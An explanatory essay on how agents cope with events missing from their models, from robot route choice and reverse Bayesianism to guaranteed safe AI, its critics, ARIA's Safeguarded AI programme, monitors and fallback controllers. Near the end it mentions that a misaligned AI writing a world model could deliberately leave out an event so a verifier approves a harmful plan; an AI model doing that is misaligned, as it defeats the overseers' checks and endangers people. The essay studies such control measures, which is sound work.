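Suppose a flood has washed away the road around the river and left the bridge standing. The worst-case robot takes the road, because in its model the road always takes 25 minutes, but it gets stuck and arrives after 600 minutes. The expected-utility robot didn't foresee the flood either, but it crosses the bridge, usually in 10 minutes.

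The worst-case robot was unlucky, but its rule also makes this kind of accident more likely. Maximin favours actions with no bad outcomes on the list, and an action may have none listed because it is safe or because the designer forgot something. Suppose ten routes each have a 1% chance of flooding, which makes the trip last 600 minutes, but the designer recorded this for only nine of them. The maximin agent picks the tenth, even if it is the slowest route on a dry day. The omission misleads an expected-utility agent less. It makes the tenth route look about 6 minutes faster than it is, so the agent picks that route only if it is at most about 6 minutes slower than the fastest route on a dry day.

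### How wide should the list be?

If floods are added to the model and either route may be washed away, both routes have a worst case of 600 minutes, so the robot can't use the worst case to choose between them. A shield that required arrival within an hour, whatever happened, would block both routes and leave the parcel at the depot. Adding events to the model makes it less likely to miss one, but if the model allows every event, the shield will approve no action.

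A designer can sometimes find a useful width in between. Suppose the robot can turn back, and would discover a missing bridge after 5 minutes or a missing road after 10. Suppose the designer is confident that a flood would destroy at most one of them. If the robot tries the bridge first, its worst case is a raised deck, which makes the trip 60 minutes. If the bridge is gone, the trip takes only 5 + 5 + 25 = 35 minutes. If the robot tries the road first, its worst case is 10 + 10 + 60 = 80 minutes. The model again gives a useful guarantee, and the worst-case robot starts with the bridge. But the guarantee depends on the assumption that at most one route is lost, and a big enough flood would destroy both.

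Engineers handle this problem by stating where a guarantee applies. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, developers write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same practice for the most capable AI systems. Both that paper and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) define a safety case as an argument about a given context. A safety case for a robot working inside a café therefore doesn't cover the same robot on the pavement outside, even if its code hasn't changed.

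A system can also change the context it operates in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a driverless car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of the same record. The conclusion also assumes that conditions on the road stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them, and the test doesn't measure how the car copes with that.

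### Adding a new possibility to old beliefs

Decision theorists call an agent *unaware* of an event if its description of the world doesn't include the event. This differs from considering an event and giving it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule can't deal with unawareness, because it only moves probability among hypotheses the agent already has.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) works out how an expected-utility agent might extend its beliefs after several kinds of discovery. The robot might learn of a new action, such as taking a ferry, or a new consequence, such as sinking. It might also discover a new link between an action and a consequence it already knew about. For example, it might know that a trip can leave it stuck, and then learn that this can happen on the road.

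Their agent keeps its attitude to known risks and the relative likelihoods of the events it already knew about. If $P$ is its old distribution and $P'$ the new one, then

$$\frac{P'(A)}{P'(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

for any two old events $A$ and $B$ with probabilities above zero. Bayes' rule also preserves these ratios when it rules out events and shares their probability among the rest. The new rule works in the opposite direction, taking probability from all the old events in proportion to make room for new ones.

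Suppose the robot learns that a flood can carry away the bridge, and gives this a probability of $\delta$. The chances that the bridge is down or raised were 0.95 and 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1, and become $0.95(1-\delta)$ and $0.05(1-\delta)$. If a missing bridge means a trip of 600 minutes, the expected time is

$$12.5(1-\delta)+600\,\delta .$$

This is below the road's 25 minutes if $\delta$ is less than about 2.1%. The decision therefore depends on $\delta$, which the rule doesn't determine. A robot whose credal set puts the chance of a raised bridge between 0.02 and 0.15 has the same problem, since it crosses only if it can limit $\delta$ to about 1.3%. Maximin over possible outcomes doesn't require $\delta$, but a robot using it would avoid the bridge however rare floods are.

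Keeping the old ratios isn't always right either. If a flood is under way, ships will probably stay in port, so the robot should now consider a raised deck less likely relative to a lowered one. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old states. For example, the robot might learn that the council has fixed the deck in place and now closes the bridge in high winds. The probability of "raised" then drops to zero, and "closed for wind" is added as a new state.

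So far the agent changes its beliefs only after a discovery. A later extension of the theory lets it assign a probability in advance to discovering something it can't yet describe, and a value to whatever it discovers. This is of limited help in choosing between actions. If the robot gives both routes a 1% chance of an unknown disaster that takes 600 minutes, both expected times change, but the bridge's is still shorter. The probability of an unknown disaster affects the choice only if the robot has a reason to assign more of it to one route, perhaps because nobody has used that route lately. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent makes a similar distinction when it avoids causing events that have never happened before.

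### Reasoning from past cases

An agent that can't list what might happen may still remember something similar. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001) developed *case-based decision theory* for agents that know neither the possible states of the world nor the possible outcomes. Such an agent prefers actions that worked well in similar situations in the past. In a simple version, it values an action $a$ by the weighted average

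$$V(a)=\frac{\sum_{c} s(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c} s(c)},$$

where $c$ runs over the remembered cases in which it took that action, $r(c)$ is the result, and $s(c)$ measures how similar the case is to the present one.

Suppose the robot reaches water across the road and has no model of floods. It remembers three other obstacles.

| Obstacle | What the robot did | Delay (minutes) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
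| Fallen tree | Waited | 90 | 0.6 |
| Street parade | Waited | 20 | 0.2 |
| Burst water main | Turned back | 40 | 0.8 |

The average delay for waiting is (0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 72.5 minutes, compared with 40 for turning back, so the agent turns back. If it had judged the water to be more like the parade than like the tree, and swapped those two weights, the average delay for waiting would have been 37.5 minutes and it would have waited. The agent now needs a measure of similarity instead of a list of outcomes, and that measure is hard to get right for something truly new.

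Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, in *Theories and cases in decisions under uncertainty*, combine this method with ordinary Bayesian learning. Their agent gives some weight to theories and some to past cases. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to it, and adds the observation to its memory.

For example, suppose the agent starts with a weight of 0.6 on one theory, 0.3 on another and 0.1 on cases. Then something happens to which both theories assigned a probability of one in a thousand. Their combined weight falls from 0.9 to 0.0009. If the cases keep their weight of 0.1, they make up about 99% of the total. If both theories had assigned the event a probability of zero, Bayes' rule would have required dividing zero by zero, but this agent could continue with its cases alone.

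HEC Paris' *Black Swans Upend Logic* (2025), based on an interview with Minardi, cites the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when governments used lessons from the Great Depression to avoid another depression. This is a single success chosen in hindsight. Gilboa and colleagues' axioms describe what using the model implies for a person's choices, but they don't show that analogies give good advice when theories fail.

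### A guarantee relative to a world model

AI researchers have argued about the same problem since 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification or to bound the probability of harm. The verifier can check each output, so nobody has to understand the neural network that produced it.

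Safety depends mostly on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to *overapproximate* these effects conservatively, which means allowing for at least everything that can really happen. For example, the claim that a car's brakes can slow it by at least 3 m/s² is a conservative overapproximation if the true figure is never below 3. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

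| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, with a specification that must hold in every possible world |

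No situation can lie outside a level 5 guarantee, but such a guarantee can cover very little. Without a world model, a verifier can check only a system's outputs, not their effects. For example, it could prove that a program never prints a password, but not that the program's advice never hurts anyone.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect, so they suggest using a logical model that specifies a set of things a person might do. The verifier then checks the system against all of them. Suppose a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² takes 4 seconds to stop, so it must assume the pedestrian could be anywhere within 12 metres of their current position by then. That is cautious but workable. It's much harder to set limits on what a person might do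 after a long conversation with a persuasive AI.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats people worry about involve bodies, minds and societies. His example of a successful proof is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounted for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

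Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, also argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model still leaves someone to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He adds that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. For example, biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so a model of how new DNA would affect people would have gaps that nobody could identify.

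*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being complete. Its predictions must all be true, but they don't have to answer every question. For example, the prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Measurements of the starting conditions can be rough for the same reason. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British research programme in this area, adds that the approach doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero. A specification can limit the probability of harm, and the verifier has to prove that the system stays within that limit.

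DNA synthesis is the clearest test of this reply. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. He notes that in 2022, researchers could simulate one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The response proposes that a verifier instead compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would need far less computing power than simulating a body.

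The easier check works only for harms that begin with a virus entering a cell by itself. A proof about surface proteins wouldn't cover another route Dickson mentions, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert the DNA into human cells. One of Dickson's readers objected that the original proposals were narrower and included machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Such a proof is more realistic, but it wouldn't cover a new pathogen. Each version makes the question easier to answer by leaving out some ways DNA could do harm.

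Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex. One is to include the chance that the model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the system is proven safe according to the model for $n$ steps, then the chance that it really stays safe is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ must be about one in 100,000. The formula is correct, but someone has to supply $\varepsilon$, and there is no record from which to estimate it for an event that nobody has thought of. This arithmetic is consistent with Dickson's guess that any real guarantees would cover only short periods. According to the response, the guarantees may be short but are still useful if the system has to earn a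 new one before it continues.

They also argue that an AI can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is fairly predictable, and that people should then be able to build an accurate enough model too. But an attacker needs only one working plan and can adjust it along the way, whereas the verifier must cover everything that might happen. The AI may also understand things that the people writing the model don't. The argument shows that some accurate models exist, but not that a safety team will have one in time.

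The most general answer from proponents of formal models is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model they are at least written down. Engineers can then audit the model and compare it with what happens, which is a good reason to prefer an explicit model, but the assumptions may still be false. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect account of one's own ignorance, which nobody can have.

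The two sides are closer on where the method can be used. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that it suits areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. It isn't meant for chatbots, because natural language is too open. A commenter asks how anyone would soundly overapproximate human psychology, given that the response lists AI that can exploit it among the dangers. The response proposes containing the AI so that its outputs reach people only after a check. That could work for an AI that plans electricity flows, but much of what people want from AI involves talking to it.

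Some critics also see a contradiction in the defence, because advocates argue that AI is dangerous enough to need rigorous guarantees but offer them only in narrow and well-understood areas. This is a reasonable objection to the advocates' priorities, although secure power grids would limit the damage that a dangerous AI could do. Critics add that a runtime monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is mistaken, because the proof shows that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for evidence that the model is wrong.

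### What Safeguarded AI has tried so far

The largest test of these ideas is a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple started the programme to show that AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified outputs.

ARIA has since changed most of that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), it announced the end of a strand that would have trained specialised AI to work with the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the same abilities. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. Her revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that strand into software for writing and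 checking formal models. She adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that modelling the physical world failed. But the programme will now do less to test whether such models can work. Software is much easier to model, since a program's behaviour follows from its code and the machine it runs on. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. She still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, and wants them to represent Knightian uncertainty as well as probabilities.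 The programme is due to end in 2027.

Much now depends on whether AI can write the formal models itself. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed having language models write them as probabilistic programs, which people could read and audit, and expected predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty. AI has since become much better at writing code. Ammann reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But a model of a flood plain is harder to check than a rebuilt program, whose results can be compared with the original's. The flood model can be checked only against observations of the flood plain, which include few of the rare floods that matter most.

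GPT-6 Astra overcame this difficulty in the ARC-AGI-3 games by testing its rules as it played, which it could do because a wrong move had only minor consequences. In a power station or a hospital, the AI would have to get much of its model right before acting.

AI could still help by suggesting events that people have missed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends an assistant that proposes additions to a model and searches for surprising counterexamples, while human experts keep control of the final version. A fully automated process would be riskier. If the same AI writes the world model and proposes the actions, any event it overlooks will be missing from both. A misaligned AI could also leave out an event deliberately so that the verifier would approve a harmful plan. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications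 and assumptions, and people will have to check those most carefully.

### What to do when the model fails

An agent will eventually meet something its model left out. A model monitor can sometimes detect this, but detection is harder when novelty is rare. Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves a new event, and a monitor catches 95% of these but raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary trips. In 1,000 trips it will raise about 21 alarms, and on average only one will be real. The response to an alarm therefore has to cause so little disruption that about 20 unnecessary uses are acceptable for each real event.

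Stopping is the simplest response, and it works well for a delivery robot on an empty pavement, but badly if the agent is in the middle of something. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that a robot carrying a heavy box isn't being passive if it suddenly stops. A car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a controller that stops balancing a power grid may cause a blackout. Stopping can also take too long. The car that discovers ice 40 metres from an obstacle crashes even though it is already braking as hard as it can.

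A designer can reduce this danger by making sure that a safe way out is always available. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with an advanced controller and a simple one. The verifier only has to check, a couple of steps ahead, that the simple controller could still recover from wherever the system ends up. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over at once. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe in the long run.

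The simple backup controller needs a more cautious model than the advanced main controller, or the same unexpected situation will make both fail. If the backup can only brake and its model allows for ice, the car has to slow down as early on dry roads as it would if the main controller allowed for ice too. The car can brake later if the backup can also avoid a collision another way, such as by steering into an empty lane.

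Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. Unlike a monitor, this doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But the system must be somewhere it can safely stop when the approval runs out.

If a person knows something the model doesn't and has time to answer, asking them is better than stopping. A driver who needs 5 seconds to understand an alarm travels 100 metres in that time at 20 m/s. But a dispatcher with a flood map has several minutes to redirect a robot that has stopped beside the water. A person who has dealt with 20 false alarms may also approve the next request without checking it. The agents that defer to a mentor or a human expert are likewise protected only if that person recognises the danger.

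Revising the model is the only response that helps the agent the next time, but it is hard because one surprise usually has several possible explanations. When the robot finds its way blocked by water, it should avoid all low ground if the river has flooded, take a short detour if a pipe has burst, and not drive at all if its camera is faulty. It can test these explanations safely only if a mistake wouldn't be disastrous, so it usually needs to stop or get help first.

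At the washed-out road, the robot could do all of these in turn: stop on the bank, ask the depot whether the bridge is still standing, and add floods to its model before setting off again. But if the water is still rising, the bank isn't a safe place to wait, and the robot will need to have kept enough battery charge to get back to higher ground.
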